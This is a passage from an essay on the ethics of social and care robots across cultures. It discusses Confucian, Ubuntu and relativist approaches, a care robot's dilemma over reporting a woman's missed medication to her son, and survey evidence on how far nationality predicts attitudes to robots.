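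A later study, *On Further Reflection... Moral Reflections Enhance Robotic Moral Persuasive Capability*, had more encouraging results. Wen, Kim and colleagues paid 119 people to count the words "a", "an" and "the" in pages of a book. In a video, the Nao robot then reminded half of them that they were obliged to provide good data, and told the other half that a good paid participant helps researchers by providing it. Some people in each group spent at least six minutes writing about what the robot had said and whether it had convinced them. Then everyone counted again. Those who reflected made an average of 3.6 fewer errors than the first time, compared with 0.2 fewer for the rest. The data were about 35 times more likely if reflection made a difference than if it did not, and about five times more likely if the choice between duty and role language made no difference than if it did.

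This supports the Confucian emphasis on reflection, but not the idea that robots should talk about roles. It may not support using robots at all. Everyone in the study heard a moral message from the robot, so we don't know whether six minutes of writing about honest work would have helped just as much without the robot. Counting articles carefully is also a rather limited form of virtue.

Other research suggests that robots help people because they do not seem judgmental. Elder's *Robots, Rebukes, and Relationships* describes students who revised their essays much more when they thought the criticism came from a machine, because they took a teacher's criticism personally. Language learners with a robot tutor made more mistakes early on, apparently because they were less embarrassed, but improved more in the long run. If shame hinders language learning, it might also hinder moral learning.

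Elder answers that robots resemble cartoons. They give the outline of a teacher or friend without a real person's history and grudges, so people can measure themselves against an ideal without feeling attacked. The idea is attractive but so far untested, and Elder proposes an experiment that varies how well people know the robot and what role it plays.

Elder advises against selling scolding robots in East Asia and gentle ones in North America. Confucian philosophers recommend shame only for some things, such as breaking one's word, and not for others, such as wearing shabby clothes. Besides, the participants in the rebuke research that Zhu and colleagues discuss were American.

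### Whether role ethics entrenches hierarchy

Roles have often kept people subordinate. Zhu, Williams and Wen cite the philosopher Kathleen Higgins, who worries that Confucian role ethics is too optimistic about the family, and that strong demands to conform could oppress sexual minorities and anyone else who fills a role in an unusual way. An old Chinese doctrine, the "three obediences", required a woman to obey her father, then her husband and, once widowed, her son. A robot that treated this as the proper relationship between the woman and her son would report the tablets at once.

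Peimin Ni, who defends role ethics, cites that doctrine as an example of what role ethics is not. In Ni's view, what is right emerges from how particular people live their roles together, not from preset standards for an abstract "mother" or "son". A mother and son who have always respected each other's secrets would have different duties from a pair who tell each other everything. Defenders can also point to the duty of Confucian juniors to remonstrate with elders who err, which *What Confucian Ethics Can Teach Us About Designing Caregiving Robots* draws on.

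Ni's reply works better for people than for robots, because a maker has to give a robot some standards before it meets the family, and Ni wants to avoid preset standards. Zhu, Williams and Wen suggest a compromise in which a companion robot starts with general duties and adjusts them as it learns about its owner. But a robot that learned from a household where the son gives the orders would probably learn to obey him. The right to remonstrate would not help his mother much either, since she could object to the report but not stop it.

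The political theorist Daniel Bell offers a more modest version of role ethics, in which roles limit what people may do but do not determine what they should do. Moral standards that do not come from roles, such as human rights, take priority. Bell points out that the duties attached to a role change over time and that one person's roles can conflict. Zhu, Williams and Wen reach a similar conclusion from a case much like the woman's. If a patient refuses medication, they say, the role of caregiver does not determine whether a robot should put her wellbeing or her agency first, so the robot needs more fundamental principles. Bell's version avoids the objection, but roles are no longer the foundation of ethics in it.

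Williams and colleagues apply outside standards when they say that robots should recognise "spouse and spouse" instead of husband and wife, to avoid patriarchal expectations. The problem is not limited to China. A community can approve of a role that nobody ought to fill, and Christine Swanton, who writes in the Western tradition, makes the general point that a role is not necessarily a good one.

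### Coeckelbergh's Ubuntu robot

Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, starts from the group instead of from pairs of roles. He thinks Western designers usually build social robots for individuals, for example to keep a lonely city-dweller company. An Ubuntu robot would have a role in a community and take its goals from what "we" think it should do. It would support the woman as a member of her family and neighbourhood, and a morning might count as successful if a neighbour had come by for tea and seen her take her tablets.

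The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein held that words get their meaning from how people use them. Coeckelbergh applies this idea to robots, arguing that a robot gets its meaning from the activities it joins, so identical hardware could mean different things in different cultures. A robot that serves coffee has to follow the local customs of coffee drinking, or people will think it has failed at the job. It may also change those customs, and people can then ask whether the change is for the better. Coeckelbergh denies that this makes ethics relative to each culture.

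Coeckelbergh acknowledges that, as a Western author using African ideas, he risks romanticising them. He also notes that Ubuntu covers many practices that vary between ethnic groups, and that many Africans live in cities where life is more individualistic. He wants people from Ubuntu cultures to have a say in the design of any Ubuntu robot. He suggests that mainly the West needs such a robot, as a way to question its own habits, and he grants some truth to the objection that Africa has more urgent needs, such as clean water.

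Two further problems matter more to a robot maker. Coeckelbergh expects that communities where people still keep each other company are unlikely to accept companion robots, but he offers no survey or trial to support this. He also does not explain who speaks for "we". If the woman's relatives all agree that her health is everybody's business, a robot that takes its goals from the group may override her wishes. Ubuntu thinkers could reply that a community that humiliates a member is failing as a community. That is a good reply, but the robot would need a way to detect the humiliation.

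### A son gives his mother a robot

By paying for the robot, the son may be doing his duty or buying his way out of it.

Sun and Li (2025) match three levels of robot care, "shallow", "deep" and "good", with three levels of filial duty in traditional Chinese ethics: supporting one's parents, pleasing them and respecting them. A robot can help support a parent by fetching things, giving reminders and calling for help. It may also please a parent who enjoys its company. Respect is harder to delegate. Confucius said that people feed their dogs and horses too, so feeding parents without respecting them is no different. A son who leaves his mother's needs to a machine and never calls her treats her much like those animals. Sun and Li also warn that robots may lead to older people being treated as objects, that the emotional bond is an illusion and that it becomes unclear who is morally responsible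 for the care.

*Confucianism and the Ethics of Social Robots in Eldercare* argues that the existing arguments for care robots do not justify them on Confucian grounds. It also argues that Confucianism is not against technology and that robots can be appropriate in the right circumstances.

A robot may sometimes be the more respectful choice. Elder cites research suggesting that older people may prefer a robot's help with bathing and using the toilet because it leaves them more dignity. A mother who would hate her son to wash her could reasonably see the robot as a considerate present, but she might also see it as a way to spy on her, particularly if nobody asked whether she wanted it.

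The gift affects the son's character as well. In *Carebots and Caregivers* (2011), Vallor argued that looking after someone teaches people empathy and reciprocity, so those who hand all of it to robots may miss some of that learning. She also recognised that exhausted carers can't learn much, and that a robot could relieve them. The effect on the son therefore depends on what he does with the time and peace of mind he gains. If the robot handles the tablets, he may spend his Sunday calls asking his mother about her week instead of her blood pressure, which would make him a better son, but he may also neglect her by no longer calling because the robot reports that she is fine. The robot's makers can influence this a little, for instance by having it suggest a call instead of sending him a reassuring weekly summary.

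### Honest and loyal at once

When the woman asks the robot to tell no one about the skipped tablets, honesty and loyalty seem to conflict. The case is difficult partly because the robot has two people to be loyal to, and partly because honesty can mean either not lying or volunteering the truth.

In a related case in the *Analects*, a governor boasts to Confucius of a man so upright that he testified against his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius answers that among his people, being upright means that fathers cover for their sons and sons for their fathers. The story supports keeping a family's secrets from outsiders, so it might justify the robot in keeping quiet to its manufacturer. It offers less guidance on whether the robot should keep quiet to the son, because he is family.

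If the son asks whether his mother is taking her tablets, the robot could refuse to answer and suggest that he ask her. This avoids both lying to him and betraying her, but it works only if the robot always refuses. If it said "She's taken them" when she had and "You'd better ask her" when she hadn't, he would soon learn what a refusal meant. The robot would have to refuse even when she had taken them, which a worried son who paid for it may find maddening.

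The robot also owes the woman honesty. It should explain from the beginning what it would report and to whom, rather than promise a secrecy that it will later break. It should also give its real reasons. Williams and colleagues point out that a robot could reason with one ethical framework and speak in the language of another, if that proved more effective, but this would make it less transparent. If the manufacturer's safety policy triggers a report after the fifth missed dose, it would be manipulative for the robot to say, "I'm telling him because I'm your friend," even though friends do sometimes break a confidence to save a life. Letting families adjust the robot's character in software would not avoid the conflict, because someone would still have to decide whether mother or son controls the settings.

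A robot that follows these policies can be honest and fairly loyal most of the time, but the policies don't specify how much danger justifies breaking her confidence. An Aristotelian would leave that to practical wisdom, which is what designers find hardest to build.

### Kindness and cruelty towards robots

A robot may also affect people's character through the way they treat it. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that cruelty to a robot is a real vice but kindness to one is not a real virtue, because only virtue requires a recipient that can feel. Coeckelbergh replied that virtue and vice should be symmetrical. He argued that cruelty, like virtue, takes practical understanding, since someone who wants to hurt a robot has to know its weak points.

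Wang and colleagues tested whether ordinary people share Sparrow's intuition. They assigned each of 146 people to one of ten levels of conduct, from very bad to very good, and each participant rated the virtue of the person in four short stories about robots. On the ten-point scale, the worst conduct scored about 3.1 on average and the best about 7.9. Both are 2.4 points from the middle of the scale, so participants praised kindness about as much as they condemned cruelty. This suggests that most people do not judge by Sparrow's view of virtue, though it does not refute that view.

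The test has weaknesses. Answers to the three questions about whether an act was permissible agreed poorly with one another (a reliability of 0.29, where researchers usually want at least 0.7). Participants also rated courage, justice, prudence and temperance so similarly that the ratings seem to have reflected a single judgement of good or bad. Philosophers' distinctions between virtues may therefore matter less to people watching a robot than to its designers.

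Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, showed 201 people videos of someone physically mistreating a spider-like, a two-legged or a humanoid robot. How human the robot seemed determined whether people gave it moral consideration, and their moral outlook shaped how they reasoned about it. Less progressive participants tended to judge the abuser's character, while more progressive ones thought more about what such behaviour might lead to. So two neighbours could both object to a boy kicking the woman's robot, one because of what it shows about his character and the other because of what he may become.

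## How much of the disagreement is due to culture

Two neighbours with the same nationality and language may have different reasons for objecting to a boy kicking a robot. Before a maker makes its robots behave differently in each country, it should therefore find out how well nationality predicts what a person thinks of robots. It should also find out whether differences in opinion between countries come from culture, since countries also differ in wealth, average age and hospitals.

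### What nationality predicts about one person

Suppose researchers ask people in two countries to rate, from 0 to 10, how comfortable they would be with a care robot at home. In this invented example, the average is 5.0 in the first country and 5.6 in the second. The standard deviation is 1.5 in both, so about two-thirds of people are within 1.5 points of their country's average.

If equal numbers of people answer in each country, the overall average is 5.3, and each country's average differs from it by 0.3. The variance between the countries is 0.3² = 0.09, and the variance within them is 1.5² = 2.25. Nationality therefore explains 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 2.25), or about 4%, of the total variance.

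If we pick one person at random from each country, the difference between their scores averages 0.6, with a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1. If the scores follow a bell curve, the person from the second country has the higher score about 61% of the time. A robot programmed to treat that person as the more comfortable of the two would be wrong almost four times in ten.

The same gap can matter a lot for sales. If only people who score above 7 would buy the robot, about 9% of people in the first country would buy it, compared with 18% in the second. The 4% may also be an underestimate, because someone who answers 5 today might answer 6 tomorrow. If half of the variance within each country were this kind of noise, nationality would explain about 7% of the variance in people's stable attitudes.

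Real surveys give similar figures. Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026), in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, analysed the answers of about 42,000 adults in 29 countries to questions about driverless cars, surgery by robots and AI taking jobs. Differences between countries accounted for only 5 to 7% of the variation in answers. Some countries still differed widely, with about 43% of adults in Finland and 82% in the Philippines worried about AI taking jobs, but many were close to the average of 60%.

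None of these percentages measures the influence of culture. They could overstate it, because they include the effects of everything else that differs between countries. They could also understate it, because a country can contain many cultures. For example, a gap between Catholics and Muslims in the Philippines would count as variation within one country.

### The belief that Japanese people love robots

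Many people believe that Japanese people love robots and Westerners fear them. In *Culture shock in the robot age*, Emily Cross quotes a version by the writer Thomas Ramge, in which robots are friends in Japan, colleagues in China, servants in America and enemies in Europe.

This belief probably has several sources. According to *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents*, Japanese media have often portrayed robots as heroes, as in *Astro Boy* and *Doraemon*. The traditional Shinto religion recognises souls in inanimate objects, which some writers think makes people more willing to accept artificial companions. According to a 2021 count, Japanese manufacturers supplied 45% of the world's robots, and the government promotes social robots.

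Surveys only partly support the popular view that Westerners worry more about robots than Japanese people do. Cross reports that people in Japan and South Korea are often more open than Europeans and North Americans to robots in social roles, such as helping with childcare or housework. Bautista and colleagues found people in both countries consistently more comfortable with driverless cars and robot surgery. But *Designing for culturally responsive social robots* describes a survey by Christoph Bartneck's team in which Japanese respondents were significantly more concerned about robots' negative effects on society than other respondents, who included Americans, Germans and Dutch people.

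In *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?*, Germans accepted the autonomous cleaning robot significantly more than Japanese respondents did. Trust and social norms were the strongest predictors of acceptance across the two countries. Germans were also more accepting if they found the robot useful and less accepting if it made them angry, while surprise and fear were directly linked to acceptance among Japanese respondents.

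These results conflict less than they seem to, because the surveys asked about different things. Someone can welcome a robot that does the ironing and still worry about how robots will affect society. Shinto is also an incomplete explanation. South Korea has little Shinto tradition, though its folk religion has spirits, and its people were as consistently comfortable with cars and surgery as the Japanese. The Philippines, another Asian country, had the highest level of concern on all three of Bautista and colleagues' questions.

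### What 50 studies add up to

Lim, Rooksby and Cross (2020), in *Social Robots on a Global Stage*, reviewed 50 studies of culture and human-robot interaction. They concluded that culture affects how people respond to robots, but in complicated ways that a division into East and West does not capture, and that people's own experience with robots matters too. They warned that the studies used very different methods and often had too few participants for their results to generalise.

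Their list of samples shows how serious the second problem is. One comparison of Japan, South Korea and China had 36 Japanese participants, two Koreans and three Chinese. Another study, on how close people like to be to a robot, consisted of two experiments, each with 12 German and 12 Arab participants. Japan and the United States dominate the list, and Cross notes that Latin America and Africa hardly appear in it.

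Small samples can produce contradictory findings like those on Japan. If the real gap between two countries is 0.6 points, as in the invented example, a team that tests 20 people from each will get a statistically significant result only about a quarter of the time. The gap in its sample must be almost one point to be significant, so a team that finds a difference will greatly overestimate it. Other teams will find no significant difference, and a few may find one in the wrong direction. A team would need about 100 people from each country to have an 80% chance of detecting the real gap.

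*Speech-touch integration for affective human–robot interaction*, a 2026 review, concludes that it is still unclear how, and in which contexts, culture affects people's acceptance of social robots.

### Individual values and nationality

If nationality predicts so little, a person's own values may predict more. Marchesi, Roselli and Wykowska (2021) tested this in *Cultural Values, but not Nationality, Predict Social Inclusion of Robots*, using an online ball-tossing game. Participants saw pictures of a man and a humanoid robot called iCub, and had half a second to choose which of them to throw the ball to. The 57 English and 58 Chinese participants in the analysis had first answered questions about collectivism, meaning loyalty to one's group and a liking for harmony within it.

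More collectivistic people threw the ball to the robot more often, whichever country they came from. Each extra point on the collectivism scale multiplied the odds of choosing the robot by about 1.16, which would raise a 50% chance to 54%.

The paper's title overstates its results, however. Chinese participants did see less closeness between Davide and iCub, and nationality explained 6% of the variance in perceived closeness, more than in the invented example. Among Chinese participants only, those more inclined to attribute intentions to robots threw the ball to iCub less often. Marchesi and colleagues speculate that people in a collectivistic culture may see a robot with a mind of its own as a threat to the group, but they admit that the results on closeness don't fit their expectations.

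The experiment has other weaknesses. The team discarded 43% of the throws because people had made them within a tenth of a second of the signal, too fast to be responding to it. Davide was a white European, so Chinese participants were choosing between a robot and a foreigner. The Chinese participants also had to be fluent in English, and they were about three times as likely as the English participants to have a master's degree.

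In *Perceptions of domestic robots' normative behavior across cultures*, Li, Milani and colleagues (2019) surveyed people in China and the United States about what a domestic robot should do. The two groups differed over how far a robot should act on its own initiative, and Londoño and colleagues cite this difference as evidence against relying on individual values alone.

Both findings could be true. Throwing a ball to a robot is a split-second choice with nothing at stake, while deciding whether a robot should act without asking is a judgement about authority in the home. People may get their views on authority from local custom even if their sociability towards robots depends on temperament. Nationality could also matter through individual values. If more people in one country are collectivistic, nationality will appear to explain their answers until somebody measures collectivism directly.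 A maker could then learn more by asking the woman with the blood-pressure tablets a few questions than by knowing her nationality.

### Blame and everyday wrongs

Moral judgements about machines have so far varied less between countries than one might expect. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024), Kneer and Christen adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Sparrow in which a general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, but its pilot bombs surrendering soldiers instead. The 307 participants lived in the United States, Japan and Germany. Half read that the pilot was human, and half read that it was an AI system that could make its own decisions.

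People in all three countries judged the bombing about equally wrong whether the pilot was a human or an AI. They held the AI pilot less responsible than the human one, and held the general more responsible when he sent an AI than when he sent a human. Country accounted for 2 to 5% of the variation in these judgements. Whether the pilot was human accounted for 16% of the variation in how responsible people held the pilot, and 8% in how responsible they held the general.

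The difference between the human and AI pilots was almost twice as large in Germany (Cohen's *d* of 1.22) as in the United States (0.62), with Japan in between. Kneer and Christen found no statistically significant evidence that this difference depended on country, but with about 100 people per country, they could easily have missed such an effect. They also point out that all three countries are rich, industrialised democracies. Still, the result fits what Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz found about blame for robots in Japan and the United States.

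A comparison with Iran involves a culture further from the West but supports a narrower conclusion. In *Iranian and American Moral Judgments for Everyday Dilemmas Are Mostly Similar* (2021), Yazdanpanah, Soltani and colleagues asked 25 hospital staff in Tehran to rate short stories about everyday conduct, such as lending money to a struggling friend, for harm to others, illegality, emotional intensity and other qualities. The team then looked for ratings that rose and fell together, and compared the resulting groups with those from an earlier American study. In both countries the ratings formed three groups, concerning broken norms, intentions and emotions.

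This shows that the ratings were organised similarly, not that people reached the same verdicts. If every Iranian had judged every lie two points more harshly than every American, the groups could have come out the same. The team had also removed four of the original 150 stories as incompatible with Iranian culture, so the comparison left out some of the cases where the two countries were most likely to disagree. And all 25 participants had been to university. A maker could reasonably infer that Iranians and Americans consider similar things when they judge someone's conduct, but not that they would agree about whether a robot should tell a son about his mother's tablets.

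### What the robot is for

People's attitudes to robots often depend more on the robot's job than on where they live. In the survey behind Hexagon's *People want robots in warehouses and factories, not hospitals or schools* (2026), 68% of adults would prefer a robot to do heavy lifting, but only 12% would choose one for caregiving. Evertiq's *Hexagon* (2026) reports that the survey covered 9,000 adults and 9,000 children in nine countries, and that 63% of the adults were comfortable with robots in factories and warehouses.

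Hexagon makes robots, so it has a stake in what its press release says. But caregivers in the United States, Mexico and Chile had a similar order of preference in the survey by Londoño and colleagues, and most of the effects in that study were small. English-speaking and Spanish-speaking caregivers also gave very similar patterns of answers about which medical settings would suit each robot. Londoño and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which the robot's own characteristics, including the importance of its task, affected acceptance more than sociocultural factors did.

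A country's position can also change with what the technology is used for, which a single ranking of countries from most to least favorable toward robots would hide. Americans were eight points above the 29-country average in worrying about jobs and were also more uneasy than average about driverless cars, but they were close to the average on robot surgery.

### Other causes of gaps between countries

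When countries do differ, age is one of the simplest explanations. In one study that Lim and colleagues list, the American participants were 43 on average, the Argentinians 33 and the Chinese 30. If people become more cautious about robots with age, these samples would have differed even if the three cultures had been identical.

Income affects what people compare a robot with. A family that can pay a nurse will ask whether the robot is as good as the nurse, while a poorer family may be choosing between the robot and no help at all. Londoño and colleagues found that affordability was an important part of acceptance. Income can also change the risks people face. A call-centre worker in Manila may have better reason to fear for her job than a nurse in Helsinki, even if they value work in the same way.

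The effects of culture are hard to separate from those of familiarity and policy. Cross notes that robots are very common in public spaces in Japan, and that the Japanese and South Korean governments support social robotics. People who often see robots in shopping centres may stop finding them strange, whatever their religion taught them about objects and souls.

Institutions can influence answers too. Bautista and colleagues suggest that answers to the question about robot surgery probably reflect people's confidence in their health-care system. Someone who trusts the local hospital to choose good equipment, and to put things right if it fails, has less reason to fear the robot. The same person might refuse the operation after moving to a country with worse hospitals.

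The remaining two causes can make people who have the same attitude give different answers. One is translation. In the American data, the rating for "socialness" belonged with the emotions, but in the Iranian study it did not belong clearly to any of the three groups. Yazdanpanah and colleagues think that Iranian participants may have taken the Farsi word to mean that a person was sociable, not that a situation involved other people, as intended. A bilingual translator had translated the questionnaire back into English as a check, and nobody had noticed a major difference.

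The other is response style, a habit of answering in a certain way, such as avoiding the ends of a scale or agreeing with whatever a question proposes. If such habits are more common in one country than another, they can look like differences of opinion. Bautista and colleagues, for instance, counted people as uncomfortable with driverless cars if they answered between 0 and 3 on a scale from 0 to 10. If people in Japan were more likely than others to choose the middle, fewer of them would fall in that range, and Japan would look more comfortable than it is. The share who answered 7 or above would be a useful check, because a preference for the middle should lower that too.

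### How a study could separate them

Researchers can adjust for age and income statistically, as long as the samples overlap. If all the Americans are over 40 and all the Chinese participants are under 35, researchers cannot work out what young Americans think by adjusting the data. For the other causes, it is usually better to choose comparisons in which one thing changes and most others stay the same.

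| Comparison | What stays much the same | What a gap would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| People from different cultural backgrounds in one country | Laws, hospitals, exposure to robots | An effect of upbringing or heritage |
| Bilingual people who answer in a randomly chosen language | The people and where they live | An effect of translation or of the language itself |
| Households that borrow a robot for three months and households that do not, chosen at random | Everything except exposure | An effect of familiarity |
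| Ratings of a care robot and of a dishwasher by the same people | Each person's response style | A view about robots in particular |

Dunigan Folk and colleagues used the first kind of comparison to study attitudes to chatbots. According to PsyPost's *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners*, they surveyed 675 university students of East Asian and European descent in Canada, and then 984 adults in China, Japan and the United States. Among the students, those of East Asian descent were more open to chatbot companionship. Canadian institutions and age are unlikely to explain this difference, because the students lived under the same laws and were at a similar stage of life. It is therefore better evidence for the influence of culture than a difference between people in Tokyo and Toronto would be. But the two groups of students may have differed in family income or in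 how much they had used chatbots. Also, people who like a chatbot's company will not necessarily want a robot in a private space such as the bathroom.

Response style matters less when people choose between options, as in the Moral Machine, instead of rating them. A respondent who never ticks 10 can still say whether she would prefer the robot to tell her son or her doctor. Before comparing averages across languages, researchers should also check that answers to the questions are related to each other in the same way in each language. The Iranian study included this kind of check. Failing it would be a good reason not to compare the averages, but a 6 in Farsi could still mean something different from a 6 in English even if the questions passed.

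With this information, researchers could see how much of the invented 0.6-point gap remained after each step. Suppose it fell to 0.5 after adjusting for age and income, and to 0.2 after adjusting for exposure as well. Culture could still be responsible for more than the remaining 0.2. People in the second country may have met more robots because their culture made them keener to buy them, in which case adjusting for exposure removes part of culture's effect. Lending robots to randomly chosen households in both countries would show how much familiarity changes people's attitudes, but researchers would need records of attitudes from before the robots arrived to learn why one country had more of them to begin with.

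## Whether robots ought to follow local morality

Suppose researchers showed that culture alone explains why most people in one country want a care robot to tell the son about the tablets and most people in another do not. The maker would know what people in each country believe, but not whether its robots ought to act on those beliefs.

### The argument and its premises

The simplest argument that they ought to has two premises and a conclusion:

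1. Cultures differ about what a robot should do.
2. What is right for people depends on their culture's morality.
3. Therefore, robots should follow local morality.

There is good evidence that cultures differ on some questions, such as how much priority to give the young in a crash, but thin evidence on others, such as whether a robot may pass on a family secret. Moral relativism, the claim that what is right depends on culture, is far more controversial than the claim that cultures differ. The conclusion that robots ought to follow local morality is about their makers, because today's robots have no morality of their own to give up. Even when designers cannot predict what an AI system will do, as Lu points out in *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026), they still decide which values to train it to respect.

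Robot designers often conclude that robots should follow local morality without mentioning relativism. *Equanimity in HRI* (2026) argues that robots should respect social norms, for instance by letting people out of a lift before getting in, and that designers should allow for differences in norms between cultures. *Culturally-attuned AI* proposes that AI agents learn their values from the culture they operate in, since what is acceptable in one culture may not be in another. This reasoning is sound for manners, because whether it is rude to enter a lift before others get out depends on what people there find rude, and a whole country can hardly be mistaken about that. A whole country could more plausibly be mistaken about a moral question, such as whether a mother may keep a secret from her son.

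### Pölzler's relativistic car

In *The Relativistic Car*, Pölzler (2021) works out what relativism would mean for a machine, using a dilemma from the Moral Machine. A car must either stay on course and kill a boy who is crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill an adult who is crossing legally.

In the simple version of relativism that Pölzler uses, an action is right if most members of a society or culture believe it is. If most people in one country believe the car should kill the boy, and most people across the border believe it should kill the adult, a relativistic car would change its behaviour at the border. If the Moral Machine's results are accurate, it would give less weight to sparing the boy after driving from Russia into China. It would follow the beliefs of the society it is driving in and ignore those of its manufacturer's country. It would also follow people's beliefs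 rather than their habits, so if most people in a country jaywalk but think it wrong, the car should treat jaywalking as wrong.

A universalist holds that killing the boy is either right in both countries or wrong in both, whatever people there believe. Pölzler infers that a car programmed on universalist principles would behave roughly the same way everywhere, within the limits of local law. This inference is reasonable for the boy and the adult, whose situation is the same in both countries. But a universal duty to keep confidences could require a care robot to behave differently where people expect different things of it.

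Universalists need not force their views on anyone. Pölzler notes that they can also believe in tolerance, though neither universalism nor relativism implies it. Ess (2020), in *Interpretative Pros Hen Pluralism*, raises the common objection that relativists contradict themselves when they demand tolerance everywhere while denying that any norm holds everywhere. A relativist can avoid the contradiction by saying that tolerance is right only where people believe in it, but then she has no grounds to object to a culture that believes in imposing its robots on everyone else.

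Pölzler's main argument for relativism is based on moral disagreement between cultures. If universalism is true, at least one side of every such disagreement is wrong, and he finds it hard to believe that so many people could be so badly mistaken. He also cites experiments in which people leaned less towards universalism as researchers made the cultural distance between the two sides more obvious.

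Neither argument is decisive, as Pölzler accepts. Some moral disagreements come from different beliefs about facts. Whole societies can also reason badly when they have something to gain, as slave-owning societies did. And disagreement might equally suggest that there are no moral truths. The experiments show how people think about morality, which is some evidence about what they mean by "right", but most people could be wrong about what morality is.

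### Racist majorities and unclear borders

The most serious objection to relativism is that it can require atrocious behaviour. If most people in a society believed that cars should spare white people before people of colour, relativism would imply that cars there ought to do so. It would also imply that anyone there who called this wrong was mistaken until she had persuaded most of the others.

Pölzler thinks the best reply is to limit relativism, as the philosopher David Wong does. For Wong, a culture's beliefs determine what is right only if they do not violate rules grounded in human nature and the human condition. Those rules could forbid the racist car while letting each society choose between the boy and the adult. This is a good reply, but it weakens the original argument, because robots should then follow local morality only within limits, and someone has to work out those limits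 without relying only on local opinion.

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher also wanted a middle position. According to *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care*, he thought people should not judge distant societies by outside standards, but he called his view contextualism, not indifferent relativism. Contextualism would help a robot maker only if it included some way to tell which features of a situation, other than local approval, make a practice right.

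Relativists also need to say what counts as a culture and what counts as a majority. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of a country, and only 20% of its members think a care robot should tell a son about missed tablets, compared with 70% of the other inhabitants. Across the country, 65% favour telling (0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 20). The robot should therefore tell every son if the whole country counts as one culture, but should not tell the sons of minority members if the minority counts as a separate culture. If a belief needs two-thirds support, the country has no shared belief for the robot to follow.

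A maker that adopted relativism would have less need to choose between consequentialism and duty-based ethics, but it would need good surveys of people's moral beliefs and would have to repeat them as those beliefs changed. Pölzler warns that relying on surveys this way makes misuse easier. A company or government could alter the wording of a question, leave some people out or invent the results, and outsiders would find it hard to tell a corrupt update from an honest one. He does not endorse the relativistic car, and thinks nobody can yet be sure whether relativism or universalism is true.

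### Reaching the conclusion without relativism

Someone who rejects relativism can still want robots to follow local morality, for at least three other reasons.

One reason for robots to follow local morality is self-government. People may be entitled to decide how machines treat them even if they decide badly, just as a country may be entitled to pass a foolish law. Pölzler expects makers in a few countries, such as the United States, Germany and Japan, to set the rules for most driverless cars, which leads to the worry of moral colonialism. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* raises a similar worry about global AI regulation and argues that regional perspectives should inform it.

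A majority that governs itself also governs the people who disagree with it. *Justice After Identity* (2026) warns that an AI system can reflect the majority's values while placing serious burdens on minorities. It treats people's preferences as evidence about how AI should behave, but not as the final standard. Answering a manufacturer's questionnaire is also a poor substitute for self-government, because respondents cannot overturn the result.

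Another reason is respect for persons. Respecting the woman may mean taking seriously the values she lives by, many of which she learned from her culture. The principle is universal, but it concerns her rather than her culture. Her nationality gives the robot only a first guess at her values, and often a poor one, so if she has rejected what most of her neighbours believe, the robot should follow her own values.

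Cars are a special case because they need to act alike. If some cars in a pile-up head for the boy and others for the adult, both may die, so Pölzler counts it as an advantage that all relativistic cars in a society would follow the same rule. One care robot can keep a woman's secret while the robot next door reports on her neighbour, so there is less reason to choose a single rule for care robots across the whole country.

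The last reason is public acceptance. Human error causes most road accidents, and Pölzler thinks driverless cars could prevent tens of thousands of deaths a year. If people adopt them sooner when the cars follow local moral views, even a universalist might accept a slightly worse rule to save more lives.

But this reasoning would also favour cars with racist rules in a racist society, since, as Pölzler himself observes, such rules would not slow the cars' introduction there. The argument is also weaker for care robots, because they are unlikely to save nearly as many lives and because the person who buys one is often not the person it looks after, so a robot that betrayed the mother's confidence might still sell very well to sons.

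### Ess's pros hen pluralism

Charles Ess proposes *pros hen* pluralism, from the Greek for "towards one", as an alternative both to relativism and to imposing one culture's practices on everyone. Aristotle noticed that people call different things healthy for different reasons. An apple is healthy because it contributes to health, while a good appetite is healthy because it is a sign of health. The word has two meanings, but both refer to health. Ess thinks that two cultures can likewise have different practices because they interpret the same norm differently.

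Ess found an example while helping to write ethical guidelines for internet research. Norway restricted recording people in public much more tightly than the United States did. In both countries, however, the expectations of the people being recorded mattered most. Ess concluded that the two countries were applying the same norm differently, so neither needed to adopt the other's rules.

The medication case partly fits this pattern. A family that hides its affairs from outsiders and a woman who hides hers from her family are both protecting privacy. Seeing this may help a German designer understand a Thai household, but it doesn't settle whether the robot should treat the son as an insider or an outsider.

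Deciding whether two practices share a norm also takes judgement. Ess relies on practical wisdom for this, but some cases would be hard for anyone to judge. One example is the conflict Ess describes between Western software designers, who took open and equal access to information for granted, and the Ngaluma, Injibandi and Banjima peoples of Australia. These communities reserve some knowledge for particular members and have rules against speaking the names of the dead.

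A robot might help a widow in such a community look through old photographs, and its designers might have it say her late husband's name to honour him. If her community avoids the name out of respect for him, Ess's account works well, because saying the name and avoiding it are both ways of following a norm of respecting the dead. The designers can have the robot avoid the name without giving up anything they believe in.

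Now suppose a visitor asks the robot for a story that only certain elders may tell. The designers think it unfair to withhold information, while the community thinks it wrong to share the story. The two sides have no evident norm in common. Someone could suggest "respect for knowledge", but a norm that equally supports telling everyone and telling almost no one rules nothing out. One could just as easily describe serving women last as a local interpretation of "respect". It would be more honest to admit the disagreement and look for another reason to favour one side, such as that the visitor may have no claim on a story that belongs to someone else.

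Agreement on the term "human dignity" is weak evidence that cultures share a norm, because people who accept the term can still disagree about a robot. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *Three challenges for a global AI ethics*, reports the criticism that people have used dignity both to defend care robots for the elderly and to oppose them. *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics* adds that the concept has clear roots in Western philosophy and Christianity, and that cultures interpret it differently.

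Pak-Hang Wong, who discussed Confucian personhood for robots, has raised three objections to Ess's pluralism. People could misuse it to justify clear evils, it may tolerate too much, and it cannot settle conflicts that require taking a stand, such as those over violence against women. Ess largely accepts these points. He replies that any ethical doctrine can be misused, that people with practical wisdom learn from their errors, and that pluralism is only one tool among several. When he has to take a stand, he starts from human freedom and the rights that follow from it, as Kant did, so he relies on a universal standard in the hardest cases. Learning from errors also does little for the people harmed in the meantime.

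### Agreement on practice without agreement on reasons

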